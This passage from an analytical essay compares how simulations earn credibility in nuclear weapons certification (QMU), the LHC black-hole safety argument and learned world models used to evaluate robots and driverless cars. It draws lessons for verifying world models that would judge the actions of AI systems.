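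With the omitted error included, the machine fails the test under one rule and narrowly passes under the other. If the errors also follow normal distributions, the second method gives a chance of failure of about one in eight. Before the discovery, it would have given about one in 700,000, which is precise but badly misleading.

### What official reviewers concluded

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) concluded that NNSA needed to refine the method and manage it better, and Congress then asked the National Academies for an independent evaluation. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* calls the method "sound and valuable". The method made the laboratories, which had concentrated on margins, pay more attention to uncertainty, and it helped them decide which experiments would be most useful. It also works well for tracking a weapon over time, since a falling ratio shows that an ageing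 part needs replacing.

The committee found more to criticise in how the laboratories calculated U. The laboratories had mostly studied how the output changed when they varied the inputs, which assumes that an imperfect code still calculates such changes well. They didn't estimate numerical errors separately, so they could blame the physics for a disagreement with an experiment when the cause was a coarse computational grid. They also had no settled way to combine uncertainties. The National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* reports that Los Alamos defined U as two standard deviations and Livermore as one, so the same evidence could have given a ratio twice as high at Livermore.

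Errors that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with, because nobody can add them to U. The committee saw comparison with experiment as the only way to measure the difference between a model's equations and nature. And a comparison covers only the experiments that people have done. The committee could find no clear way to estimate a simulation's error in an experiment that nobody has yet carried out, and concluded that this has to rest heavily on expert judgement. V&V 40 leaves the same gap when it asks assessors to judge applicability. (Critics of the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider extended the worry from single models to whole arguments.)

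The committee also distinguished two situations that the same percentage can describe. In one, manufacturing varies and 90 percent of devices work. In the other, all the devices are practically identical and the scientists are 90 percent sure that they all work. With two devices, the chance that at least one works is 99 percent in the first case but only 90 percent in the second. An omitted model error usually produces the second situation, because it affects every weapon of the same type at once. A back-up protects against such an error only if it differs in the relevant respect, as Littlewood and Rushby's simple second channel was meant to.

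According to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, the 2007 assessment explicitly applied QMU to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one the scientists assumed to be most important. The committee warned that blind use of the method could hide other ways a weapon could fail, and that increasing one margin could reduce another. It considered QMU a useful part of the assessment but never sufficient by itself.

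Later reviews have been fairly favourable. In 2009 the National Academies found that the laboratories were using the archive appropriately, and repeated that only comparison with data can assess physics that a model treats badly or leaves out. *New report reviews science and engineering quality at national security laboratories* (2013) reports that a National Research Council committee found no problem of scientific quality that would prevent certification, but identified several issues that could erode the laboratories' work. Schroeder and colleagues at Sandia are more critical on one point, writing that there is still no formal process for judging the credibility of a QMU analysis and that, without one, decision-makers may trust the results too much.

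### Staying close to tested designs

Experts can judge weapons more easily if the weapons change very little. The U.S. Code therefore requires changes to the stockpile to stay consistent with basic design parameters by using, as far as feasible, components that engineers understand well or can certify without nuclear tests. An earlier National Academies study, quoted by the Acronym Institute, called this "change discipline". It mattered less during the testing era, when tested new designs generally replaced old ones.

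For a new warhead, the National Academies' committee wanted the laboratories to show that the design was "close" to tested ones and to fill any gaps with experiments. It strongly preferred interpolation, where a design lies between two that have worked, to extrapolation of the kind that misled the Columbia analysts. The direction of a change also matters, because a large change away from a failure threshold may be safer than a small one towards it.

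The laboratories had no agreed measure of how close a new design was to earlier ones. The committee suggested adapting statistical measures such as the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a new case lies from a group of old ones relative to the group's spread. This would make the argument easier to check, but the distance would include only the properties someone chose to measure, so two designs could score as almost identical and still differ in the property that makes the new one fail.

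NNSA warned in 2007 that small changes from repeated refurbishment could accumulate until a warhead was far from its tested design. Miller compares the weapons refurbished so far to a restored 1980s Chevrolet, but he says the programme is now starting to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones. He thinks the new designs remain within the range that has been well tested. Since most of the evidence is classified, outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

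The bomb dropped on Hiroshima is an example of success without such a precedent. The United States had never tested a bomb of that type, and the designers predicted its yield to within a factor of two. The committee calls this remarkable, but an error that large would be unacceptable today.

### The debate on resuming tests

In September 2025 Mark Schneider of the National Institute for Public Policy published an argument for resuming explosive tests. As Miller quotes him, more than 30 years without tests have made the weapons less reliable, and relying on simulation is like putting an aircraft into service without ever flying it. Schneider also calls certification a "quasi-political exercise" in laboratories with vested interests. On 29 October President Trump ordered the resumption of nuclear testing, though officials did not say whether he meant explosive tests.

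Miller replied in November, in a personal assessment, that testing isn't currently necessary. He argues that nuclear tests alone were never enough to certify a weapon, because there were too few of them, they covered only some conditions, and the tested device often differed from the one in the stockpile. Experts judged whether to certify a weapon then, as they do now. He also objects to the cost of testing, which was $548 million in 1985. That is about $1.65 billion in today's money, half of what NNSA now spends on research, testing and engineering.

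Miller is right that a handful of tests could not measure reliability. By the 3/p rule, even showing a failure rate below 1 percent would take about 300 successful tests of each type of weapon. But his argument applies better to manufacturing variation than to a model error shared by every weapon of a type. If either all of those weapons work or none do, a single explosion could reveal which. This seems the best technical reason to test, and Schneider's aircraft comparison makes most sense as an argument about shared errors. Miller answers that scientists have compared the effects of ageing with the margins and found the remaining risk so small that a test would hardly reduce it. That is persuasive only if U includes all the important errors, and the National Academies could not establish in general that it does.

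Miller helped create the programme he defends, so Schneider's complaint about vested interests applies to him. However, in 1992 he told Congress that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing, and he says later evidence changed his mind. He regards overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories and thinks a few successful demonstrations could make it worse. He recommends a broad external review of the basis for confidence, since the last one was in 1999.

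The official technical position has not changed. *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright told senators in May 2026 that the laboratory leaders and Strategic Command's commander had again certified the weapons. According to Gulf News' *Iran 'weeks away' from nuclear threshold, warns US*, he said at the same hearing that there was "no need for explosive testing" for reliability, but added that the president might have other reasons to test.

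Those reasons are mostly political. The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests* reports that in March 2026 a senior State Department official accused China and Russia of secret explosive tests and called American restraint an "intolerable disadvantage". Both countries deny the accusation, and some experts dispute it. Opponents fear that if the United States tests, other countries will too. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, adds that those countries could then catch up in nuclear knowledge, where the United States has an advantage because it carried out about half of all tests. The administration has not said clearly whether it will resume explosive tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

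### How close this comes to total influence

Simulation has a high but not total influence on the certificate. Scientists need it to predict how an aged nuclear subsystem would behave, because no other permitted method can. NASA would probably not call its influence "controlling", since there are data from similar weapons and the two design laboratories can check each other with different codes. But both laboratories use the same archive and much of the same physics, so their codes may share some errors.

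The consequence of an error also differs from that in the highest-risk cell. A wrong certificate mainly means that a weapon fails to perform if somebody orders its use. This could matter enormously in a war, or earlier if an adversary found out, but the failure itself doesn't cause an explosion. Accidental detonation needs separate evidence, because confidence that a weapon will work when intended doesn't show that it can't go off by accident. The 2007 assessment had not yet applied QMU to safety.

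A world model for a new AI system could have some of the same support as these simulations. Its developers could archive ordinary actions and their outcomes, including small failures. The nuclear archive also contains failures, such as tests with unexpected yields or none, which help show where the thresholds lie. But even in more than a thousand tests, scientists rarely tested a weapon right at a threshold. The developers of a world model would have no records of the catastrophes it was supposed to prevent, and they couldn't deliberately approach the point where harm becomes irreversible.

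The practice of staying close to tested cases would be easier to copy. An operator could allow the AI to take only actions similar to those for which the model's predictions had already proved correct. This would make the AI less useful, since people would often want it for new tasks, and it would require a way to measure similarity, which the weapons laboratories lacked. A stored weapon also changes slowly and doesn't choose how it is used, whereas an AI system that searches for the best plan may find one that looks good only because the world model is wrong about it.

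If a laboratory director loses confidence in a nuclear weapon, the president can order an underground test explosion, and a weapon that fails there hurts nobody. Developers would have no such full test for the AI actions that matter most. They could try some actions in a contained setting, but they would then have to show that the results apply outside it. Directly testing an approval of a possibly catastrophic action would require letting the AI take that action.

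## The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 17-mile ring in which protons collide at almost the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth and consume it. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, opponents filed suits in Hawaii and at the European Court of Human Rights to stop the machine. No trial run could have tested the danger safely, because the trial might have created the black hole. Nobody could have removed a growing black hole either, so there was no independent barrier. The decision to switch on the LHC came closer to the highest-risk cell than the decisions about spacecraft, reactors or weapons, although CERN could have avoided the risk by leaving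 the machine off.

### Why a lasting black hole seemed unlikely

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) is the fullest study of the danger. Mangano worked at CERN and belonged to the five-person safety group that wrote *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). The review starts with the weakness of ordinary gravity. An LHC collision releases up to 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts), about the energy of two colliding mosquitoes, and under general relativity this is far too little to make a black hole. It could be enough only if space has hidden extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances, as some theorists had speculated.

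Even then, the black hole should vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes radiate energy and shrink, and one this small would last roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Physicists broadly accept his result, but no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect the radiation directly. Giddings and Mangano also argued more generally that, in quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would protect a black hole made from the constituents of protons. They then assumed that all this was wrong and calculated what a stable black hole would do.

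### What the stars rule out

An older argument was that collisions like the LHC's had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth since it formed. Ellis and colleagues calculate that more than 3 × 10²² of them had enough energy to match an LHC collision, which is equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes.

The weakness of this argument is that the products move at different speeds. To create an object of mass M by hitting a stationary proton of mass m, an incoming particle needs an energy of at least

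E = M² / 2m

with the masses expressed as energies. For an object of 14 TeV this is about 100,000 TeV. The black hole would carry that energy away with it and could fly straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two protons with equal energies meet head-on, so a black hole might emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

Electric charge solves part of the problem, because most of these black holes would start out charged, and physicists have thoroughly measured how matter slows charged objects. The Earth would stop those with masses up to about 7 TeV and the Sun would stop much heavier ones, yet both have survived for billions of years. This argument leaves out only neutral black holes. A charged black hole would have to lose its charge by the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles. That process depends on much the same physics as Hawking's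 radiation, so it would be odd for one to work without the other.

Giddings and Mangano considered this odd case too. They looked for bodies dense enough to stop a fast neutral black hole and chose white dwarfs, which pack about the mass of the Sun into the volume of the Earth, and neutron stars, which are denser still. Where they were uncertain, they assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. The results depend on the number of dimensions, counting time as one:

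| Dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | Tens of thousands of years or more | Thousands of years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

The Sun has about five billion years left, so only the top row describes a danger to the Earth. In that case, cosmic rays should long ago have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano list eight suitable stars, some of them more than a billion years old. They calculate that even if all high-energy cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which would produce far fewer black holes than protons would, a white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years.

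The safety argument depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger short-range form to its ordinary one. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black holes would grow too slowly to endanger the Earth, and if it is above about 1.5 nanometres, the evidence from white dwarfs rules the black holes out. Both arguments apply between the two figures, which gives the result some margin.

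CERN's group also considered strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks and might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter. It relied on measurements from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven. Particles emerged from RHIC's collisions as if from a furnace at more than a trillion degrees, which would melt strangelets. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot, with a lower density of the protons and neutrons from which strangelets form. Ellis and colleagues noted that the first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei would be enough for an initial check of this furnace model, so part of the strangelet argument could be tested early.

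### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, objected to the way people use such arguments. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster gives the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, and these cases can't overlap, so

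P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report usually provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose it is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. Then

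P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A flaw could also mean that the report overstated the risk, but its figure is one in a billion, so the true risk could be lower by at most that amount.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, all of which must be good enough:

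P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculations)

"Probing the Improbable" gives historical examples of errors in a theory, a model and a calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his time did not include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 after one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Castle Bravo is the most relevant because its designers were experts in a hard science who knew that the stakes were high.

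"Probing the Improbable" takes its error statistics mostly from medicine. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying.

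This evidence makes a flaw rate of one in a billion impossible to believe, but it is a poor guide to the actual rate for the LHC. A rounding error seldom reverses a paper's conclusion, and a drug chart does not get the line-by-line scrutiny that hostile readers will give a safety calculation. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) nevertheless uses the medical figures to suggest that the LHC assessment had a 1-in-10 or 1-in-100 chance of being in error. It correctly treats the chance of an error as an upper bound on the risk, but the actual risk could be far lower.

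The safety case for RHIC is closer to the LHC's. One analysis used about 30 steps of reasoning to bound the risk from strangelets at 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, over a million times the calculated bound. The RHIC work also contained actual mistakes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that another team calculated an upper bound of 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called it comfortable. After the physicist Adrian Kent criticized this, the team changed the figure to 1 in 50,000 and no longer claimed to judge what risk was acceptable. Kent argues in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the published bounds were not small for a catastrophe of this size. With a world population of 6.5 billion, a risk of 1 in 50,000 means 130,000 expected deaths.

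The argument also had a subtler flaw, in that it counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets do not. This flaw went unnoticed until 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years and Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed it out. They corrected for it using data on when planets formed, and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

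### How likely disaster is if the argument fails

According to Reason, Michelangelo Mangano heard Ord present the paper at Oxford in July 2008 and objected, "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord replied that the method is meant only for experiments that could threaten humanity's survival, but Mangano could still ask how anyone decides which experiments those are. Ord and colleagues give a better answer in the paper, where they argue that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems equally likely to do so and the two risks cancel.

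That answer shifts the dispute to P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The blog post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* explains how to think about it. Discovering a flaw in an argument takes you back roughly to what you believed before you heard it. If you trust the argument 99 percent, it can reduce your estimate by a factor of 100 at most, however small the number it produces. The lowest total risk the argument can justify is therefore about

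chance of a flaw × probability of disaster without the argument

For the collider, the second term could be very small. Suppose the evidence from stars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being worthless. A disaster would still require gravity to be strong at LHC energies (say, a 1 percent chance), black holes to be stable (0.1 percent), and the stable ones to lose their charge (10 percent) and grow quickly in the Earth (10 percent). Multiplying these four invented figures gives 10⁻⁷, and including the 1-in-1,000 chance brings the total risk to 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one expected death.

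Ord and colleagues are much less willing to assume a low value for P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. For illustration, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, which allows a total risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15 percent, and they call it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. They conclude that CERN's report should not have been the last word. According to Reason's correction, Ord's own estimate of the overall risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

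The upper end of Ord's range looks too high. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, it implies a 10 percent chance of losing the Earth if the safety argument is flawed, which is hard to accept when so many unlikely things must go wrong together. But the calculation that gives 10⁻¹⁰ isn't secure either, because its inputs are beliefs about untested physics, and a serious mistake in the theory could make several of them wrong at once. Reasonable choices of P(X|not A) therefore change the answer by several orders of magnitude, and there are no data on how often failed arguments of this kind have concealed a catastrophe.

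The known flaws in collider arguments have so far been harmless. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, found that Giddings and Mangano had oversimplified their estimate of how many black holes the Earth would trap. At a more powerful collider, the same simplification would miss roughly half of them. The mistake did not affect the conclusion that the LHC is safe, because Giddings and Mangano's main argument already assumed that the Earth would trap some. This suggests that many flaws count toward P(not A) without raising the risk much, so anyone who includes minor errors in P(not A) must use a correspondingly low value for the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument.

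### Arguments that fail for different reasons

Using several independent arguments reduces the chance that all of them are flawed. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way, with arguments from black hole decay, electric charge and the survival of stars, each meant to hold if the earlier ones fail.

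Sandberg, one of Ord's co-authors, applied the idea to another scare in *It is hard not to write satire* (2008). Someone had claimed in court that the LHC's liquid helium might explode in a burst of nuclear fusion. Sandberg counted about seven independent arguments against this. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven fail is 10⁻²¹. He was surely right to dismiss the scare, but the figure isn't believable, because the chance that one misunderstanding affects all seven arguments must be far greater than 10⁻²¹.

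Having several arguments adds less confidence when they can share a mistake, as was true of the diverse safety channels of a reactor. For example, the white-dwarf and neutron-star arguments both depend on estimates of how many black holes cosmic rays produce.

The arguments about decay and charge also share some physics, but here the overlap strengthens the safety case. A black hole is dangerous only if it is stable and neutral. If physicists are wrong about Hawking's radiation, they are probably also wrong about the similar process that removes charge. Black holes produced by cosmic rays would then stay charged and stop in the Earth or the Sun, and this would have been happening for billions of years without visible harm. The consequences of two arguments failing together therefore matter, as well as how often they do so.

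### Whether the stars are an observation or another model

The survival of white dwarfs is an observation, but its relevance to the LHC depends on models. Astronomers infer a star's age from its cooling and its mass from its spectrum. One of the best examples on Giddings and Mangano's list is about 2.5 billion years old and has an estimated 1.17 times the Sun's mass, but another method gave a lower mass. Physicists must also calculate how many black holes cosmic rays would produce on such a star, whether the star would stop them and how fast they would grow.

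Some errors in these models matter less than they seem to, because they affect the star and the Earth alike. If physicists have overestimated how easily collisions make black holes, they have done so for both the star and the LHC. A black hole's growth depends mainly on the long-range pull of gravity and on the surrounding matter, which physicists understand much better than the inside of a black hole. Giddings and Mangano find that a black hole grows about 19,000 times as fast in a white dwarf as in the Earth, largely because the star is denser.

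In the terms of V&V 40, the stars are a comparator, and the differences in speed and density are a problem of applicability. This comparator is still much better than none. It lowers the influence of the theories about decay and charge, because someone who distrusts both can still rely on the evidence from the stars. Collisions in nature may also have tested for dangers that nobody has thought of, which a list of theoretical arguments cannot do. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction hardly affects the evidence from white dwarfs, since people on Earth would survive to notice if distant white dwarfs kept exploding.

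The LHC's safe operation is weaker evidence about black holes than the survival of stars is. If a black hole would take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth, we can infer almost nothing from a few decades without disaster about whether one is growing. The LHC's experiments have been more informative. According to Sokolov and Pshirkov, they helped rule out some theories in which gravity becomes strong at energies low enough for the collider to produce black holes.

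The evidence from stars also applies only to a particular range of energies. Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the analysis for a proposed collider of 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's energy. They ruled out stable charged black holes but not every kind of neutral one. In theories with six dimensions, white dwarfs exclude the neutral ones only if gravity becomes strong below 7.3 TeV, and the new collider might produce them even if gravity becomes strong above that energy. More data on cosmic rays could help rule out these remaining cases. Until then, approving the larger collider would mean relying more on the theory that black holes decay, although the argument for the LHC is unchanged.

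### What this means for a credibility grade

Better evidence within an argument eventually stops reducing the total risk. The table keeps the chance of disaster after a flaw at 1 in 1,000 and varies the other two quantities:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Total risk with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw | Total risk with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
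| 1 in a billion | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Lowering the estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion makes almost no difference in either column. A team whose estimate is already one in a billion would do better to look for mistakes, ask outsiders to repeat the work by another method, or find a safeguard that works even if the argument is wrong.

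Verification and validation can also lower the chance of a flaw, but a higher grade under V&V 40 doesn't show by how much. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent considers even a one-in-a-million probability of error alarmingly high when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a million such safety arguments fail would require three million comparable arguments, all known to be sound.

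## Learned world models that judge robots and driverless cars

A learned world model gets its predictions from data, whereas most of the models so far, from Crater to the weapons codes, use equations that people wrote down. Developers train a neural network on recordings, often video, until it can generate a plausible continuation of a scene after a given action. Nobody has to program the physics of a soft toy or a crumpled bag, so such models appeal to companies that need to test robots and cars in many different situations. They are probably the closest existing technology to the world model that guaranteed-safe AI would need. Their developers can also compare many of their predictions with reality, which physicists could not do with black holes.

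### Google DeepMind's comparison with real robots

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, checked a learned simulator against more than 1,600 trials on real ALOHA 2 robots, which have two arms and work at a table. The programs under test were policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. A typical instruction was to put the top right red grapes into one compartment of a grey box.

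The simulator is a version of Veo 2, a Google model that generates video from text. Veo starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a coherent video remains. Choromanski and colleagues trained it further on robot recordings to generate what the robot's four cameras would see next from their current images and a list of planned arm positions. The policy responds to the generated images with new movements, the simulator generates their effects, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

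The first comparison used conditions similar to those in the training data. The team ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were lower.

The second comparison used unfamiliar conditions. An image editor altered a photograph of each scene by adding a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or a new object for the robot to handle. The team then recreated the edited scenes on real tables as closely as it could. For the policy that had done best in the first comparison, the simulator predicted that the toys would reduce success least and the new objects most, and the real trials showed the same order. The correlation between predicted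 and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would mean that plotting one against the other gives an exact rising straight line.

The team also used a measure of ranking errors called the mean maximum rank violation. For each condition, it finds the other conditions that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it and takes the largest gap in real success among them, or zero if there are none. It then averages these gaps:

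MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator misorders i and j, otherwise 0)

Here R is the real success rate and n is the number of conditions. The result was 0.06, which is low, but any value above zero means the simulator misordered at least one pair. If it reversed only one pair among four conditions, the real success rates of those two differed by 12 percentage points. The correlation also comes from only four points. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7 percent of the time.

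The evidence is stronger when the other policies are included. Choromanski and colleagues ran five policies under each type of change, and the predictions again correlated strongly with real success, especially for new backgrounds and added toys. With new objects, all five policies usually failed, so there was little difference between them to predict. According to the paper, earlier researchers had compared learned simulators with real robots only on tasks like those in the training data, so testing in unfamiliar conditions is an advance.

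The team admits that the simulator has trouble with contact, particularly when the objects are small. In one generated video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The team also acknowledges that eight seconds is very short, and aims in later work to generate a minute or more of video that stays consistent across all the cameras.

The simulator underestimated how often robots would complete ordinary tasks, but that is no reason to think it overestimates how often they would hurt someone. A video that wrongly shows a gripper dropping a block lowers the predicted success rate, but one that leaves out a hand in the gripper's path makes the robot look safer than it is. Treating the low predicted success rates as a safety margin would be a mistake similar to the one the Columbia analysts made when they called Crater "conservative".

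### Why good average predictions can miss rare harm

Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to search for dangerous behaviour. They generated scenes that contained a hazard, such as a knife, a hot object or a person within reach, and paired them with requests that left the safe action unclear. They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can block those without simulation. In one scene the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the simulated gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

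These tests show that some of the dangers the simulator finds are real. Licensing a robot based on the simulator alone would also require knowing how often the opposite error occurs, where the simulated robot behaves safely and the real one injures somebody. Measuring that rate would require real trials in many hazardous scenes where the simulation had predicted safe behavior, and the paper reports no such figure. It notes that real safety tests can endanger people and equipment, and that props are not fully representative. The danger that makes a simulator useful therefore also makes it hard to validate. The team recommends combining large-scale simulation with careful small-scale tests on hardware, so the decision would not rest on the model alone.

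A hypothetical comparison of three policies shows how much the usual measures can miss:

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Real injuries per 10,000 episodes | Predicted injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 20 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 70% | 5 | 0 |
| C | 70% | 60% | 1 | 0 |

The simulator ranks the policies perfectly, so its rank violation is 0, and the correlation between predicted and real success is 1, but it is wrong about every injury. Choosing policy A for its high success rate would cause 20 times as many injuries as choosing policy C. Real trials of ordinary size would probably not reveal the problem, because 80 trials of each policy would have an 81 percent chance of producing no injuries. Counting each injury as a failed task would lower policy A's success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

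Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a simulator that labels every action safe is right 99.99 percent of the time but prevents no harm. The probability p in the expected-loss formula is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, multiplied by the fraction of harmful actions that the simulator approves. By the 3/p rule, showing that the simulator approves fewer than 1 percent of harmful actions would take about 300 actions known to be harmful, and the simulator would have to reject them all. Robot developers could perhaps collect 300 cases of minor harm, such as broken cups and pinched gloves, but nobody could collect that many catastrophes.

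### Waymo's generated streets

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, uses a learned model to create driving situations that its cars seldom or never meet. Waymo (2026) describes the model as an adaptation of Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that was trained on a very large collection of videos and generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and data from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The driving software can therefore respond to the same kinds of sensor data on a generated street as on a real one.

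Engineers can change a generated scene with a written request, rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or alter what Waymo's car does. They have simulated a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road. They can also use a recorded drive to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Older methods, which reconstruct a scene from recordings, produce visibly broken images when the new route differs too much from the recorded one. Waymo says its model stays realistic and consistent, although quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations.

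Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely the generated drives match real ones. Realistic images are good evidence that the software is receiving suitable input, but they do not show that a generated driver brakes as a real driver would. Waymo has no drives of its own involving an elephant to compare with the simulation. Its engineers can still learn a lot if the simulated car fails to notice the animal, because they can investigate the failure and fix it. If the car does well, that is much weaker evidence that it would cope with a real elephant, which may behave differently from the generated one.

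Waymo doesn't rely on simulation alone. It calls simulation one of three pillars of its approach to safety, and its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by the time of the announcement. The learned model can therefore have moderate influence in judging whether the service as a whole is safe, and close to total influence in judging whether the car can handle a tornado. The blood-pump study had the same pattern.

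### What regulators ask of simulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. Manufacturers can use simulation, track tests and road tests as evidence, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where these apply to the places and conditions the vehicle is designed for. On a track, for example, the car must avoid a pedestrian dummy that crosses at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy that crosses at 15 km/h. On the road, it must handle junctions and obey traffic rules.

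Manufacturers that use simulation must also show that their virtual tools are credible. The method closely resembles those of NASA and V&V 40. Whether a tool needs a full credibility assessment depends on the harm an error could do and the influence of the simulated results, and the assessor decides in borderline cases. A full assessment covers much the same factors as in those methods, including the origin of the data and the competence of the team. The authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests to check the complete set of tools.

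Like the FDA, the regulation sets no numerical limit for the difference between simulation and reality. The manufacturer chooses the tolerance and justifies it for the purpose of the test. If the results are uncertain, it must add a suitable safety margin. The regulation's most demanding sentence, on applicability, requires enough validation scenarios that the tools will "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". Choosing more scenarios can't guarantee this, and the regulation gives no test for whether a manufacturer has achieved it.

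Unlike the FDA's device guidance, the requirements apply to any simulation model, including one learned from data. Some of the checks suit a learned model poorly. For example, engineers can test an equation solver on problems whose exact solutions they know, but there is no exact solution to compare with a street scene generated by a learned model. Other checks suit learned models well, such as the requirement that if a model's output varies randomly, the manufacturer must measure the variation and be able to repeat any run exactly. This lets an engineer who sees a simulated crash reproduce it.

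A footnote in the regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible target. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. Even a record as long as Waymo's 200 million miles would be too short, since it amounts to 10 million hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. A company could simulate 30 million hours, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulator's treatment of fatal crashes.

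The EU has also limited how many people an error could affect. Since 2022 it has allowed driverless vehicles on the market under a small-series scheme that caps registrations at 1,500 of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that cap first for automated valet parking, where cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h. It adds parking tests, such as stopping for a small object behind a curve or on a ramp. It does not change the credibility assessment or the ban on approval by simulation alone.

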